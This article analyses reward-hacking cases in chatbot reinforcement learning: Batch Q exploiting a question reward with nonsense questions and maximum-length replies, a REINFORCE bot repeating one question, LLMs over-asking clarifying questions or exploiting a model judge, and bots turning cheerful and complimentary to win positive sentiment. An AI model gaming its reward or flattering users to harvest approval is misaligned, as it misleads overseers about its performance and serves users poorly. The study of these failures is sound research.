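Batch Q, the lowest-rated bot in the last table of Case 2, is the plain offline Q-learning chatbot from the MIT studies. Part of its reward was for asking questions. In the one conversation its developers printed, it asks a question in every turn, but the questions make little sense and each reply runs on until it reaches the maximum length. The developers described this as a bot exploiting its reward. They are probably right about the questions, but the training method also had a fault that can ruin a bot even when the reward is good.

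### One log, many possible rewards

Jaques and colleagues began with over 40 chatbots trained in the usual way to predict text from film dialogue and a Reddit forum for casual conversation. They put the bots on a website that let people chat with them in real time and stored the exchanges. After the team removed one-character messages, profanity and invalid input, the log contained 14,232 pairs of user messages and bot replies in 2019 and had grown to 45,179 in 2020.

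A program went through this log and calculated a reward for each reply, based on the reply itself or on what the user wrote next. The team could therefore try out a new idea of good conversation by calculating a different score from the same log, without collecting more chats. Each new bot started as a copy of the best Reddit-trained chatbot, which in 2020 had 76.6 million parameters. Training each new bot took about half an hour on a single graphics card.

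The logged replies came from many different bots, but none came from the bot being trained. If that bot wrote a sentence that no earlier bot had written, the log contained no user reaction to it.

Paid workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk then chatted with the new bots and rated them on seven-point scales for quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy. Eighty workers took part in 2020, and each rated seven or eight bots after at least six turns of conversation with each one. This was a better test than the one in 2016, when judges only read conversations between two copies of a bot. The ratings may be slightly too high, because the team saved three versions of each bot from different points in training and picked the best by chatting with them.

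### Half a point for a word, half for a punctuation mark

The question reward is the simplest formula in any of these studies:

question score = 0.5 if the reply contains "how", "what", "where", "why", "when" or "who"
+ 0.5 if it contains a question mark

In 2019 this score was one of seven in a weighted total. Jaques and colleagues kept its formula in 2020 but changed the mix of scores in the total.

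| What the score measures | Weight in 2019 | Weight in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Question word and question mark in the bot's reply | 0.157 | 0.10 |
| Laughter in the user's answer | 0.153 | 0.10 |
| Number of words in the user's answer | 0.148 | none |
| Positive sentiment in the user's answer | 0.142 | 0.10 |
| Sentiment improving during the conversation | 0.142 | none |
| Similarity between the bot's reply and the user's message | 0.138 | 0.30 (two scores) |
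| Number of turns in the conversation | 0.120 | none |
| Positive sentiment in the bot's reply | none | 0.10 |
| Little repetition by the bot | none | 0.30 (two scores) |

The question score had the largest weight in 2019 and was the only one of the seven that depended only on the bot's own reply. The bot could always score points by including a question mark, whereas the points for laughter required somebody to laugh.

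The team had some evidence on whether users liked being asked questions. For the 2020 study, they computed 30 candidate scores and compared them with users' votes on individual replies. They wrote that they trained on the scores that matched the votes. Conversation length did not match, and it is absent from the 2020 mixture. The case for the question score is less clear. The appendix names four scores for the bot's own behaviour that matched the votes: positive sentiment, laughter and the two repetition scores. The mixture includes the question score even though it is not on that list.

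### "where did you say to me?"

In the printed conversation, the user opens with "hey, what's up?" Batch Q's reply starts with "where did you get??", followed by a remark that something sounds exciting, the question "how do you work for you" and a question about whether the user wants to talk. The user says yes. The second reply starts with "where did you say to me?", has more about wanting to talk, and ends with two compliments on how good the user is.

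The second reply's question score is easy to work out by hand. The other replies in this table are invented. The last column uses the 2019 weight.

| Reply to "yes, i want to talk to you!" | Question word | Question mark | Score | Share of the total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch Q's reply, starting "where did you say to me?" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.157 |
| "Good, I've been on my own all day." | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
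| "Do you have any pets?" | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.078 |
| "What a nice thing to say." | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.078 |
| "Where?" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.157 |

The sensible statement scores zero. The sensible question about pets scores half a point, half as much as Batch Q's nonsense, because it contains none of the six words. A remark that isn't a question also scores half a point.

According to Jaques and colleagues, Batch Q only asked questions and used the maximum of 30 tokens (words or punctuation marks) in every sentence. "Only" is a slight exaggeration, since both printed replies contain statements as well as a question. The first reply breaks off mid-phrase. Of the 46 words in the two replies, 12 are "you".

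### How people rated it

These are the 2020 ratings for Batch Q and for the chatbot it had been before reinforcement learning, each an average of 40 ratings.

| | Quality | Fluency | Diversity | Relatedness | Empathy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 2.65 | 3.83 | 4.05 | 2.43 | 3.08 | 16.03 |
| Batch Q | 1.30 | 2.85 | 1.15 | 1.23 | 2.18 | 8.70 |

The lowest possible total is 5, because each scale starts at 1. An average of 1.15 for diversity means at least 34 of the 40 raters gave the lowest mark, assuming they could only give whole numbers. The confidence intervals for the two totals, ±1.93 points for the original bot and ±0.97 for Batch Q, are far apart.

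Jaques and colleagues had already printed the same conversation in 2019, so the transcript is not a sample of the bot that scored 8.70. The 2019 version of Batch Q had learned from the smaller log and that year's mixture of rewards. Its ratings were 1.87 for quality, 2.36 for fluency, 2.20 for diversity, 1.91 for relatedness and 2.58 for empathy.

Those five numbers add up to 10.92, but the printed total is 11.91. In the other rows of the table, the ratings add up to within 0.02 of the total, so either this total or one of the five ratings is probably a misprint. The 2020 appendix reprints the row unchanged. The discrepancy makes little difference to the main comparison, because the starting chatbot in that set scored 18.59.

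The two versions of Batch Q seem to have failed somewhat differently. The 2019 version was rated 1.98 points lower than its starting chatbot for fluency and 2.46 lower for diversity. The 2020 version was rated only 0.98 lower than its own starting chatbot for fluency, but 2.90 lower for diversity. It was rated about as fluent as the better of the two KL-control bots with mixed rewards (2.88), which the team presented as producing plausible language. The later bot's main fault was that its replies were too much alike, so the broken grammar in the transcript fits the 2019 ratings better.

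### Overrating what the log does not contain

In 2020 the team wrote in the transcript's caption that the bot exploits the reward for questions. In the main text, they used the same conversation as an example of a fault in offline Q-learning that leads a bot to use unrealistic phrases that are not in the log. Readers cannot tell from a transcript alone whether a badly chosen reward or a badly estimated one produced a given sentence.

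The second problem, extrapolation error, occurs when a program trained on a fixed log learns to favour an action that is rare or absent in the log. The program still has an estimate for that action, because the network produces a number for every word in every context, but the log contains little or no data to correct it. Drawing on earlier work by Scott Fujimoto and others, Jaques and colleagues note that such an estimate can be arbitrarily bad.

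Suppose the bot has started a reply with "where did you" and is choosing the next word. All the numbers here are invented.

| Next word | Times in the log at this point | True value | Bot's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "go" | 200 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| "live" | 150 | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| "say" | 0 | 0.30 | 0.90 |

Training has corrected the estimates for "go" and "live" against hundreds of logged cases, but the estimate for "say" is a by-product of what the network learned about other words in other sentences. It could just as well have been 0.1, which would have done no harm because the bot would never have picked the word. At 0.90, it is the highest of the three, so the bot continues with "say".

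In live conversation, with a step size of 0.5, one disappointing attempt would lower the estimate from 0.90 to 0.60, and a second would lower it to 0.45, below the estimate for "go". Offline, the estimate can stay at 0.90 no matter how long training lasts.

The error also spreads to words that are in the log, because each word's value includes the best estimate for what follows, multiplied by a discount factor (0.5 in 2020). If "you" earns no immediate reward, adding it to "where did" should be worth 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.25. Because the estimate for "say" is inflated, the bot instead learns a value of 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.45, and so overrates "you" as a step towards "say".

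A large vocabulary makes this worse, because the bot picks the highest of many estimates. Suppose every option is equally good and the errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.1. On average, the highest estimate will be about 0.14 too high in a game with eight possible moves, and about 0.40 too high with 20,000 words to choose from.

Jaques and colleagues also tested Batch Q on CartPole, a standard reinforcement learning exercise with no conversational reward to exploit. In CartPole, a program pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on top of it. The team trained Batch Q using only logs of another program's attempts, with 50 runs for each kind of log. When the log contained only the moves of a fully trained program, Batch Q failed to learn the task, even though the reward was sound and there were only two possible moves. An expert rarely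 lets the pole come close to falling, so the log contained little information about what happens after a bad move.

### Where the questions came from

The chatbot most likely asked a question in every turn because it was rewarded for asking questions. Extrapolation error can inflate the value of any phrase missing from the log, whether it is a question, a statement or a string of commas, so it doesn't explain why the chatbot favored questions in particular.

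The evidence for this is limited. The 2020 paper reports how sentiment, laughter and repetition differed between the bots, but it doesn't count questions. The original chatbot may already have asked many, since people do in casual conversation. The bot trained on the same rewards with KL-control, the penalty for drifting away from ordinary language, asked no question in either of its two printed replies, so the reward did not produce the habit under every training method.

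It is also unclear whether Batch Q did well on the reward as a whole. Both printed replies earn the full question score, but most of the other scores depended on how users reacted. The 2020 ratings include a combined measure of those reactions, in standard deviations from the average. Batch Q scored 0.01 and the original chatbot −0.04, which is almost no difference. The questions are therefore a fairly convincing case of specification gaming on one term of the reward, which did not depend on users' reactions. There is no sign that the bot found a way to score well on the rest.

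### Where the broken grammar came from

Under the question score, "where did you say to me?" earns the same reward as "where did you go?" A bot that optimized only this score would gain nothing by either breaking its grammar or keeping it intact. The reward therefore explains why training did not repair the grammar, but something else must have damaged it.

Extrapolation error is one possible explanation, since the bot could choose a phrase like "say to me" because it overestimated the phrase's value. Another is that the network forgot some of its English. The team measured how far each bot's word probabilities moved from those of the original chatbot, and without a penalty they moved away quickly and continued to do so. Q-learning was overwriting the same weights that held the network's knowledge of English, and hardly anything in the reward depended directly on that knowledge.

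One comparison suggests that a reward for questions does not by itself ruin a bot's English. Among the 2019 bots, one trained only on the question score, with KL-control, got 4.31 for fluency, compared with 4.34 for its starting chatbot. *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2020), a later version of the 2019 paper, presents the KL-control penalty in its abstract as a way to reduce extrapolation error. But the penalty also keeps a bot from losing its English and from optimizing any one reward too far. Because it works against all three possible causes of bad English, its success cannot show which one was at work.

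In another experiment, which separates the causes better, the team trained a version of Batch Q with more cautious estimates and left the reward unchanged. The network calculated each estimate of future reward five times, with a different random part switched off each time, and training used the lowest result. When an estimate is uncertain, the five results should differ widely and the lowest should be well below the average, so the method should give lower values to words that the log has little data on.

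The cautious version made little difference. In 2020 the total rose from 8.70 to 9.38, well within the margin of error. Jaques and colleagues credited the method with a modest improvement in fluency, but in the ratings they were discussing, fluency fell from 2.85 to 2.15. In the older set, fluency rose from 2.36 to 2.46, but the misprint makes it unclear whether the total rose too. The cautious version scored 11.07, which is lower than Batch Q's printed total of 11.91 but higher than 10.92, the sum of Batch Q's ratings.

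Forgetting may have done more damage than overestimation. The remedy for overestimation, which was to take the lowest of five estimates, may also have been too weak. Nearly the same network produced all five, so they could all be too high.

### Where the length came from

No score in either mixture directly rewarded the bot for writing long replies. The two length scores in the 2019 mixture counted the user's words and the number of turns. In 2020 the team also measured the length of the bot's replies but gave it no weight. A long reply could lose reward under the 2020 mixture, because the bot was penalised for repeating words within a reply. The question score didn't reward length either, since a bare "where?" earned the full point.

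The answer may depend on how the program assigned rewards to particular words, which the papers don't specify. Each reply had one reward, but the bot learned word by word. If the whole reward came with the last token, discounting would favor short replies. With a discount factor of 0.5, a point at the end of "where?", which is two tokens long, is worth half a point when the bot chooses the first token. At the end of a 30-token reply, it is worth about two billionths of a point. A bot that estimated these values accurately would therefore choose "where?" as its whole reply.

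The program may instead have attached the reward to every word of the reply. Each extra word would then have earned more reward, while stopping would have given the user a chance to end the conversation. In that case, using all 30 tokens would have been a good way to collect reward, and the length would be a second example of gaming, one that exploited how the program assigned the reward rather than the formula for a good conversation.

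Extrapolation error alone could also have produced the long replies. The symbol that ends a reply is one entry in a 20,000-word vocabulary. Once the bot has written something as strange as "where did you say to me?", the log no longer covers the context, so the bot's estimates for every entry are guesses. Some other word will nearly always have a higher estimate than the end symbol. The bot adds that word, which makes the context stranger still, and continues until it reaches the length limit.

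Training took only half an hour, so another run could easily have narrowed this down. If Batch Q had learned from the same log without the question score and still filled all 30 tokens, the question score could not have been the reason for the length. If it had also stopped asking questions, that would have confirmed that the question score caused them. Jaques and colleagues trained bots on single rewards only with KL-control, so there is no such run to compare.

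## Case 4. One question asked again and again in self-play

In 2019, Saleh and colleagues ran an experiment close to the one missing from Case 3. They trained bots on a question score alone, and they describe no penalty for drifting away from ordinary language. One of the bots found a question that earned the reward and kept asking it. Extrapolation error cannot explain this result, because the bots practised in simulated conversation instead of learning from a log, so they received the actual reward for each reply they tried.

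### Three turns each against a fixed copy

The team started from a seq2seq chatbot trained on 109,000 conversations from a Reddit forum for casual chat. For each practice conversation, the program drew an opening line at random from this data. The bot and a copy of it then took three turns each, making seven utterances with the opening line. Only the bot learned from the exchange, while the copy kept the weights it had before reinforcement learning.

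A reply earned the question reward if it contained both a question word and a question mark. This was slightly stricter than the formula behind Batch Q's questions, which gave half a point for either one. "What a nice thing to say." has no question mark and "Do you have any pets?" has no question word, so neither earned anything now. "Where?" still earned the full reward.

The team also standardised the rewards by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. If the program calculated the mean and standard deviation from recent replies, and 90% of those were questions, another question would receive 0.33 and a statement −3. The penalty for a statement would therefore grow as statements became rarer, which would push the bot towards asking a question in every turn.

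### Adjusting the words or the whole reply

Saleh and colleagues trained two bots from the same starting chatbot, one with REINFORCE at the level of single words and the other with their own method, variational hierarchical reinforcement learning (VHRL). Before the starting chatbot writes a reply, it calculates a mean and a spread for each of 600 numbers, then draws each number at random from a bell curve with that mean and spread. The part of the network that writes the words uses these numbers as a hidden summary of the reply to come, so two draws can lead to different replies to the same message.

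Word-level REINFORCE changes only how likely the words are, given the summary. VHRL also changes how likely each summary is:

change in weights ∝ R × [α ∇ log p(summary | conversation) + β ∇ log p(reply | summary, conversation)]

R is the reward from this point on, and α and β set how strongly it affects each level. When a question earns the reward, the first term makes similar summaries more likely, and the second makes the words of that question more likely. The team expected this to help with qualities of a whole sentence, such as repetition.

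A bot can earn the question reward with one word and one punctuation mark, so it doesn't need VHRL's help. Word-level REINFORCE earned more of this reward than VHRL did. Saleh and colleagues attributed this to the bot quickly learning "a single, repeated question", which let it "trivially optimize" the reward.

### The best and the worst bot from one formula

The team recruited 100 Mechanical Turk workers for two rating studies. The workers chatted with each bot for at least three turns, and longer if they liked, then rated the conversation on seven-point scales. The first study covered ten bots, one for each combination of the two methods and five rewards. The rewards were the question score and scores for positive sentiment, similarity to the user's message, avoiding repetition and avoiding toxic language. Only the second study included the bot from before reinforcement learning.

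| Bot | Quality | Fluency | Diversity | Relevance to the user | Sum | Printed total | Chat length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question reward, REINFORCE | 2.39 | 4.08 | 2.45 | 2.31 | 11.23 | 9.80 | 12.98 |
| Question reward, VHRL | 3.27 | 4.86 | 4.47 | 2.88 | 15.48 | 14.14 | 11.68 |
| The eight bots with other rewards | 2.51–3.00 | 3.92–4.58 | 3.67–4.41 | 2.22–2.84 | 12.32–14.64 | 11.14–13.12 | 10.66–12.36 |
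| Before reinforcement learning (second study) | 2.84 | 4.53 | 4.43 | 2.47 | 14.27 | 14.27 | 10.94 |

The VHRL question bot came first on all four scales. The REINFORCE question bot had the lowest total and came last for quality and, by more than a point, for diversity, but it was not the worst for fluency or relevance. Its English remained fairly good, unlike Batch Q's in the printed transcript. This supports the view that rewarding questions does not by itself damage grammar.

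The printed totals for the first study seem to be wrong. All ten are 1.18 to 1.56 points lower than the sum of the four ratings, and the paper doesn't explain why. The totals for the second study do add up. The question bots rank first and last among the ten either way, though the discrepancy affects comparisons with the original chatbot. By the printed totals, even the VHRL question bot (14.14) did slightly worse than the chatbot it started from (14.27), but by the sums it did 1.21 points better.

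This is the clearest case of specification gaming so far. The REINFORCE bot scored high on the reward, but people disliked its conversation and rated its diversity about two points below the original chatbot's. Comparing across two studies is a weakness, but the first study has its own control. Its four bots trained with REINFORCE on other rewards had diversity ratings between 3.86 and 4.28. REINFORCE therefore didn't make every bot monotonous, and the VHRL bot shows that the question score didn't either, so the problem came from combining them.

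The paper does not quote the repeated question, and it prints sample conversations only for VHRL and for the bots without reinforcement learning. In its sample, the VHRL question bot first asks "what do you do for fun?" The user says they like reading, and the bot asks "what do you like to do in your life?", which is nearly the same question. Its third reply is a statement, "i'm in the same boat", and its fourth asks what kind of music the user likes. Three of the four replies earn the reward. Under the formula, the bot could have earned more by replacing its one statement with a question.

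One Transformer chatbot trained without reinforcement learning also repeated a question. In its sample conversation about music, it asks "what kind of stuff do you listen to?", the user answers that they like pop, and it asks the same thing again. The question bots started from a different model. The Transformer's diversity rating was 3.23, below the original chatbot's 4.43 but above the REINFORCE question bot's 2.45.

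### How training settles on one question

Every question that meets the formula gets the same reward, so a bot that asked a hundred different questions would get as much reward as one that repeated a single question. Saleh and colleagues don't explain why REINFORCE led to a bot that repeats one question. A likely reason is that REINFORCE raises the probability of the replies it samples, and it samples common replies more often than rare ones.

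This invented batch of ten replies shows the effect. The average reward of 0.6 serves as the baseline and the step size is 0.5.

| Reply | Times in the batch | Reward above or below the baseline | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "What music do you like?" | 5 | +0.4 each | 50% | 85% |
| "Where did you learn to sail?" | 1 | +0.4 | 10% | 8% |
| "I like music." | 4 | −0.6 each | 40% | 8% |

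The question about sailing earned the full reward but became less likely, because the music question was reinforced five times and the sailing question only once. The music question will be even more common in the next batch. A question that comes up often in an early batch by chance gains a lead that later batches tend to increase.

VHRL could show the same effect, because its formula includes the word-level term. It may have kept more variety because part of its learning went into the summaries. Many different summaries can lead to questions, and the bot still draws its summaries at random. It may also have optimised the reward less thoroughly, as its lower question score suggests. The team did not test either explanation.

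The question score depended only on the bot's own words, so three identical questions scored as much as three good ones. Even if the copy had answered "You just asked me that", the score would have been the same. The copy also could not stop the habit by getting annoyed or leaving, as a person might.

### People chatted longest with the worst bot

People rated the REINFORCE question bot worst of the ten bots but had the longest chats with it, with an average length of 12.98. The VHRL bot trained to avoid repetition had the shortest chats, averaging 10.66, and the second-highest ratings. Across all ten bots, the correlation between chat length and the sum of the ratings is −0.57. Without the REINFORCE question bot it is −0.13, so chat length was almost unrelated to ratings among the other nine.

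Saleh and colleagues followed earlier work in using chat length as a measure of engagement, and in their second study they took longer chats with a VHRL bot to mean that users were more interested. A bot that keeps asking the same question could lengthen chats for other reasons. A question gives users something obvious to type next, and some workers may have kept going to see whether the bot would ever say anything else.

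This counts against the hope that real users will discourage a bot from repeating itself. The 2019 reward mixture of Jaques and colleagues included a score for the number of turns. If Saleh and colleagues had used such a score with real users, it would have given this bot a higher score than any of the other nine.

### How many questions people want

A bot rewarded for every question gets the highest reward by asking one in every turn. *What makes a good conversation?* (See et al., 2019) tested whether people want that many, using a seq2seq chatbot with an extra input that could be set from 0 to 10. At setting 3, for instance, three tenths of the training replies contained a question mark, and the network learned to ask questions at about that rate. The training involved no reward.

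More than 100 crowdworkers tried each version of the bot. In each six-turn chat, the worker and the bot played strangers with invented biographies getting to know each other. The scores in this table include a correction for strict and lenient raters, and most have a standard deviation of 0.10 to 0.13.

| Replies containing a question | Engaging (1–4) | Good listener (1–4) | Avoids repetition (1–3) |
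|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0% | 2.84 | 3.10 | 2.87 |
| 17.3% | 2.88 | 3.14 | 2.82 |
| 48.9% | 2.88 | 3.24 | 2.78 |
| 65.7% | 2.99 | 3.11 | 2.81 |
| 79.7% | 2.87 | 2.94 | 2.67 |
| 99.5% | 2.74 | 3.00 | 2.68 |
| Human partner (28.8% in the human data) | 3.04 | 3.32 | 2.79 |

People found the bot most engaging when it asked questions in about two thirds of its replies, and thought it listened best when it asked them in about half. But the differences were small. The bot that almost never asked anything was nearly as engaging as the one that asked in four replies out of five. The gap between the best and worst engagement scores, 0.25, was only about 1.8 times its standard deviation.

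The lowest score, at 99.5%, may also be partly due to repetition. See and colleagues normally discouraged their bot from reusing pairs of words from its earlier turns, which made it hard to ask many questions because so many contain "do you" or "what is". With this control in place, the highest setting produced questions in only 79.7% of replies. To reach 99.5%, the team had to loosen the control, and the bot's reuse of word pairs rose from 1.3% to 7.6%.

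Repetition mattered more to people than the number of questions. The plain chatbot, which had no control over either, asked a question in 80.9% of its replies and scored 2.29 for engagement. When the team suppressed repetition, engagement rose to 2.82. That gain of 0.53 is about twice the difference in engagement between the best and worst question rates. The share of replies with a question also fell, to 50.0%, but this probably explains little of the gain, since the bots in the table with rates of 79.7% and 48.9% were almost equally engaging. The two question bots of Saleh and colleagues also fit this pattern, since people liked the one that varied its questions and disliked the one that did not.

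The plain version asked questions in 80.9% of its replies, although nobody had rewarded it for asking them. The rate came from the way the program chose words. It kept the 20 best partial sentences at each step and finally picked the best complete one. When the program instead took the most probable word each time, the same network asked questions in 6.5% of its replies. A high rate of questions is therefore poor evidence of reward gaming unless the comparison bot chose its words in the same way.

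Only 11.9% of those who chatted with the bot that asked a question in 99.5% of its replies said it asked too many questions. See and colleagues caution that their participants were told to get to know each other, and that people may tolerate constant questions less in real social life.

They also tried a cruder way to get more questions, by raising the probability of question words and question marks while the bot was writing. When they raised it too far, the bot wrote "What???????" and "Who? When? How?" Either reply would have earned the full question reward that Saleh and colleagues used.

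### Rewarding large language models for questions

In 2025 and 2026, several groups again rewarded models for asking questions, this time using large language models. The goal was usually for the model to ask for important information the user had left out instead of guessing. The rewards depended on what a question achieved, so a question mark alone was not enough, but models still learned to ask too many questions.

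Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026), in *When and What to Ask*, removed details from exam questions and listed what was missing. A second language model judged each of the trained model's questions against the list. The trained model earned 0.8 points for asking about some of the missing details and 1 point for asking about all of them. It lost 0.8 points for asking about none of them or for asking about something irrelevant, and 2 points for answering before the last turn or for still asking on the last turn. The team trained another model the same way to challenge false claims in a user's message.

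In Li, Wu and Meng (2026), *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, the reward depends on how much the user's reply helps. A frozen model estimates the probability of the correct answer with and without that reply:

gain = log p(correct answer | conversation with the reply) − log p(correct answer | conversation without the reply)

Under CIGAsk, a repeated question should earn almost no reward, because the conversation already contains the information. The method also adds 0.3 for asking when a query is ambiguous. It deducts 0.3 for failing to ask in that case or for asking when the query is clear.

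| Model | What the researchers counted | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, trained on missing details | Conversations with a redundant question | 0.3% | 3.0% |
| Same model | Clear tasks on which it asked anyway | 0% | 37.5% |
| Zhao and colleagues, trained on false claims | Conversations with a redundant question | 0.8% | 46.3% |
| Same model | Clear tasks on which it asked anyway | 0% | 50% |
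| CIGAsk, 7 billion parameters | Clear queries on which it asked anyway | 0% | 26.0% |

All three models got better at their main task. The first correctly answered 61.5% of the incomplete exam questions, up from 33.2%. But every count of unnecessary questions also rose. The figures for clear tasks in the second and fourth rows are uncertain. All the printed shares are multiples of one eighth, so the test may have contained only eight such tasks.

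The extra questions are unsurprising given how Zhao and colleagues scored the model. It lost 2 points for answering too early but only 0.8 for a pointless question, so asking lost fewer points when it was unclear whether the request was complete. Every training conversation they describe also started with a message that had something missing or wrong, so the model got no practice in recognising when a request was already clear. They regard the extra questions as a secondary drawback that developers can tune.

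CIGAsk did train on clear queries and lost reward for asking about them. This probably helped, since the same kind of model, when simply told to ask first, asked about every query, clear or not. But only 16% of the queries in that dataset are ambiguous. If the test queries have the same mix, about 61% of the conversations in which the model asked a question began with a clear query.

A reward given every turn can also make conversations too long. In *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a teaching model to find out whether a simulated student preferred stories or hands-on activities. One of their rewards depended on how confidently a classifier could identify the student's preference at each turn. Another depended only on how much that confidence had increased since the previous turn.

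Suppose the classifier starts at 50%, reaches 90% after the student's first answer and stays there. The first reward gives 0.4 in every turn, so a ten-turn lesson totals 4.0 and a five-turn lesson 2.0. The second gives 0.4 once and then nothing, however long the lesson lasts. The teacher with the per-turn reward did learn to prolong its lessons, and a teacher with a logarithmic version of the second reward did not. An automatic judge preferred the lessons from the teacher with the logarithmic reward in 81% of comparisons. In the printed example of a prolonged lesson, the teacher asks about learning styles only once and fills the remaining turns with more and more ideas for stories. Wan and colleagues used only simulated students, so it is unknown how real students would have reacted.

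A model can pick up the habit of asking questions even when nobody deliberately rewards it. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) used a small language model to judge replies. The trained models exploited the judge by asking unnecessary clarifying questions and repeating recent turns word for word, among other tricks. Better filters and a reward based on length stopped some of these tricks but led to new ones. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), by contrast, the reward came from a model that predicted when users would react with a heart, and the trained chatbots asked about half as many follow-up questions as before. They learned to say goodbye instead, because users tended to give hearts at the end of a conversation.

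Other designs limit questions from the start. *Reasoning While Asking* (2026) rewards questions only if the final answer is correct. *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help* (2025) allows a robot a fixed number of questions without penalty and rewards only the relevant ones. *CollabLLM* (2025) scores a reply by how the conversation goes afterwards. In its example, a question about how to process a text file scored higher than an immediate answer based on wrong guesses.

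Most of these limits depend on something chit-chat lacks, such as a correct answer, a list of missing details or a task to complete. A check for repeated questions is easier to transfer. *IntentRL* (2026), which trains a model to ask about a user's aims before a long research task, compares the meanings of the model's questions and penalizes repetition from the first repeat onwards. The same check would have reduced the REINFORCE question bot's reward as early as its second turn.

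## Case 5. Cheerfulness under sentiment and laughter rewards

A program can detect a question by its question mark, but it needs a classifier to judge whether a sentence sounds happy. The studies in Cases 3 and 4 used one to reward chatbots for positive language, either the bot's own or the user's, and also rewarded bots for making users laugh. Several of the bots became noticeably cheerful, and users often answered them warmly but did not rate the conversations any higher. In 2020, users gave the bot rewarded for its own positive language the lowest total rating of all the single-reward bots.

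### Emojis and a count of "ha"

DeepMoji is a neural network that learned from a huge number of tweets to predict which emojis they contained. For any sentence, it gives a probability for each of 64 common emojis. Jaques and colleagues watched how well it detected users' feelings in online chat, then gave each emoji a weight, so that happy emojis raised the score and unhappy ones lowered it:

sentiment score = Σ (weight of the emoji × its probability)

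Suppose a user writes that their dog has just died. This example has three emojis instead of 64, with invented weights and probabilities.

| The bot's reply | Smiling face (weight +1) | Thinking face (weight 0) | Crying face (weight −1) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm so happy for you!" | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| "I'm so sorry. How old was she?" | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | −0.6 |

The cruel reply scores 1.3 more than the kind one, because the program reads only the reply and not the message about the dog.

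The 2019 program measured laughter by counting how often "ha" occurred in the user's answer. The 2020 version also looked for other signs of laughter, such as "lol". The count probably excluded the "ha" in words like "what", "that" and "have", since Jaques and colleagues describe laughter as extremely rare. Even in the ten best conversations for each training method, only the bots with KL-control, the penalty for drifting away from ordinary language, made anyone laugh. The count doesn't distinguish between laughter at a joke and laughter at the bot's nonsense.

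The 2019 mixture included a third emotional score, for sentiment that improved during the conversation. It depended on whether the user's happiest moment came after the unhappiest one. A bot could therefore earn it by insulting someone and then apologising, although no bot is reported to have done so.

### Rewarding the bot's mood or the user's

A bot can exploit a reward for its own positive words just as it can exploit the question reward, by repeating a sentence that scores well.

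As long as users remain polite, a bot can also use a stock phrase to exploit a reward for their positive words, even though it doesn't write those words itself. People tend to answer a kind remark politely whether or not they are enjoying the conversation. If a bot wishes someone a great day, they will usually thank it, and a sentiment classifier will probably score the thanks as positive.

The printed transcripts fit this explanation. In both the 2019 and 2020 transcripts, the user greeted the bot with "hey, what's up?" and the bot did not answer the question. The 2019 bot, a KL-control model trained on the mixture of rewards, said that it was glad to see the user and happy that the user was not alone. The user thanked it and called this very nice. The 2020 bot replied, "i hope you have a great day and i wish you the best", which the user called very sweet. It then said that it was so excited,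 and so excited to meet new people.

### How the researchers measured the drift

Jaques and colleagues noticed in 2019 that all the bots trained on users' reactions had learned to use "more cheerful and supportive language". They suggested that such language had drawn positive reactions in the logged conversations. They then wrote lists of phrases and checked how often the bots' replies contained them. The 2020 study added a list of compliments.

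| List | Phrases, leaving out minor variants |
|---|---|
| Polite | "thanks", "please", "I'm sorry", "no worries", "have a great day", "may I", "if I may", "if you don't mind" |
| Supportive | "congrats", "happy for you", "keep it up", "keep your head up", "it will get better", "you'll be fine", "you'll be okay", "you'll get it", "you're right", "you're not alone", "that's a good idea", "I'm in the same boat", "I'm in a similar situation", "sorry you're going through", "if it makes you feel better", "if you feel like you need to vent" |
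| Cheerful | "beautiful", "excited", "glad", "great", "happy", "the best", "good time", "looking forward", "nice to hear", "really nice" |
| Compliments (2020) | "I like you", "I love the way you", "you're a good", "you're the best", "you're beautiful", "you are so beautiful" |

All three of the bot's replies in the 2019 transcript contain a phrase from the cheerful list. The first also contains a supportive phrase, and the second contains a polite one, "i'm sorry", although there is no obvious reason for the apology.

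The lists are a rough measure. "I'm not happy" counts as cheerful, and "i'm in the same boat" would count as support, even though the question bot in Case 4 said it to a user who liked seeing friends and taking fun classes. The researchers also wrote the lists after seeing what the bots said, so the counts can show how strongly each bot drifted but could easily miss a change that nobody had noticed.

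By these counts, the bot trained to make users laugh was the most supportive and cheerful of the 2019 single-reward bots. The bot trained to get longer answers from users became very polite. Jaques and colleagues don't explain why a laughter reward produced encouragement instead of jokes. One likely reason is that laughter was rare in the log, so the reward was zero for nearly every reply and training depended on the few exchanges in which somebody had laughed. People laugh in friendly conversations, and a program could learn friendliness more easily than humor from so few examples.

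There is no clear sign that the laughter bot achieved what it was trained for. Jaques and colleagues report that the bot trained on users' sentiment drew more positive sentiment from new users, but they found the link between reward and result less clear for most of the other bots, including the laughter bot.

### Warm reactions and low ratings

The table's total again includes fluency and relatedness, which are not listed separately. The last column is the combined measure of users' reactions from Case 3, in standard deviations from the average. The 2019 rows use the figures that Jaques and colleagues reprinted in 2020.

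| Bot | Quality | Diversity | Empathy | Total | Users' reactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, before reinforcement learning | 2.65 | 4.05 | 3.08 | 16.03 | −0.04 |
| 2020, rewarded for its own positive words | 1.90 | 1.88 | 3.20 | 12.05 | 0.14 |
| 2020, rewarded for the user's positive words | 2.60 | 2.90 | 3.23 | 14.40 | 0.05 |
| 2020, rewarded for the user's laughter | 2.53 | 3.05 | 3.08 | 14.28 | 0.01 |
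| 2019, before reinforcement learning | 3.11 | 4.66 | 3.45 | 18.59 | −0.05 |
| 2019, rewarded for the user's positive words | 2.47 | 3.23 | 3.23 | 15.40 | 0.04 |
| 2019, rewarded for the user's laughter | 1.96 | 2.33 | 3.20 | 12.98 | −0.01 |

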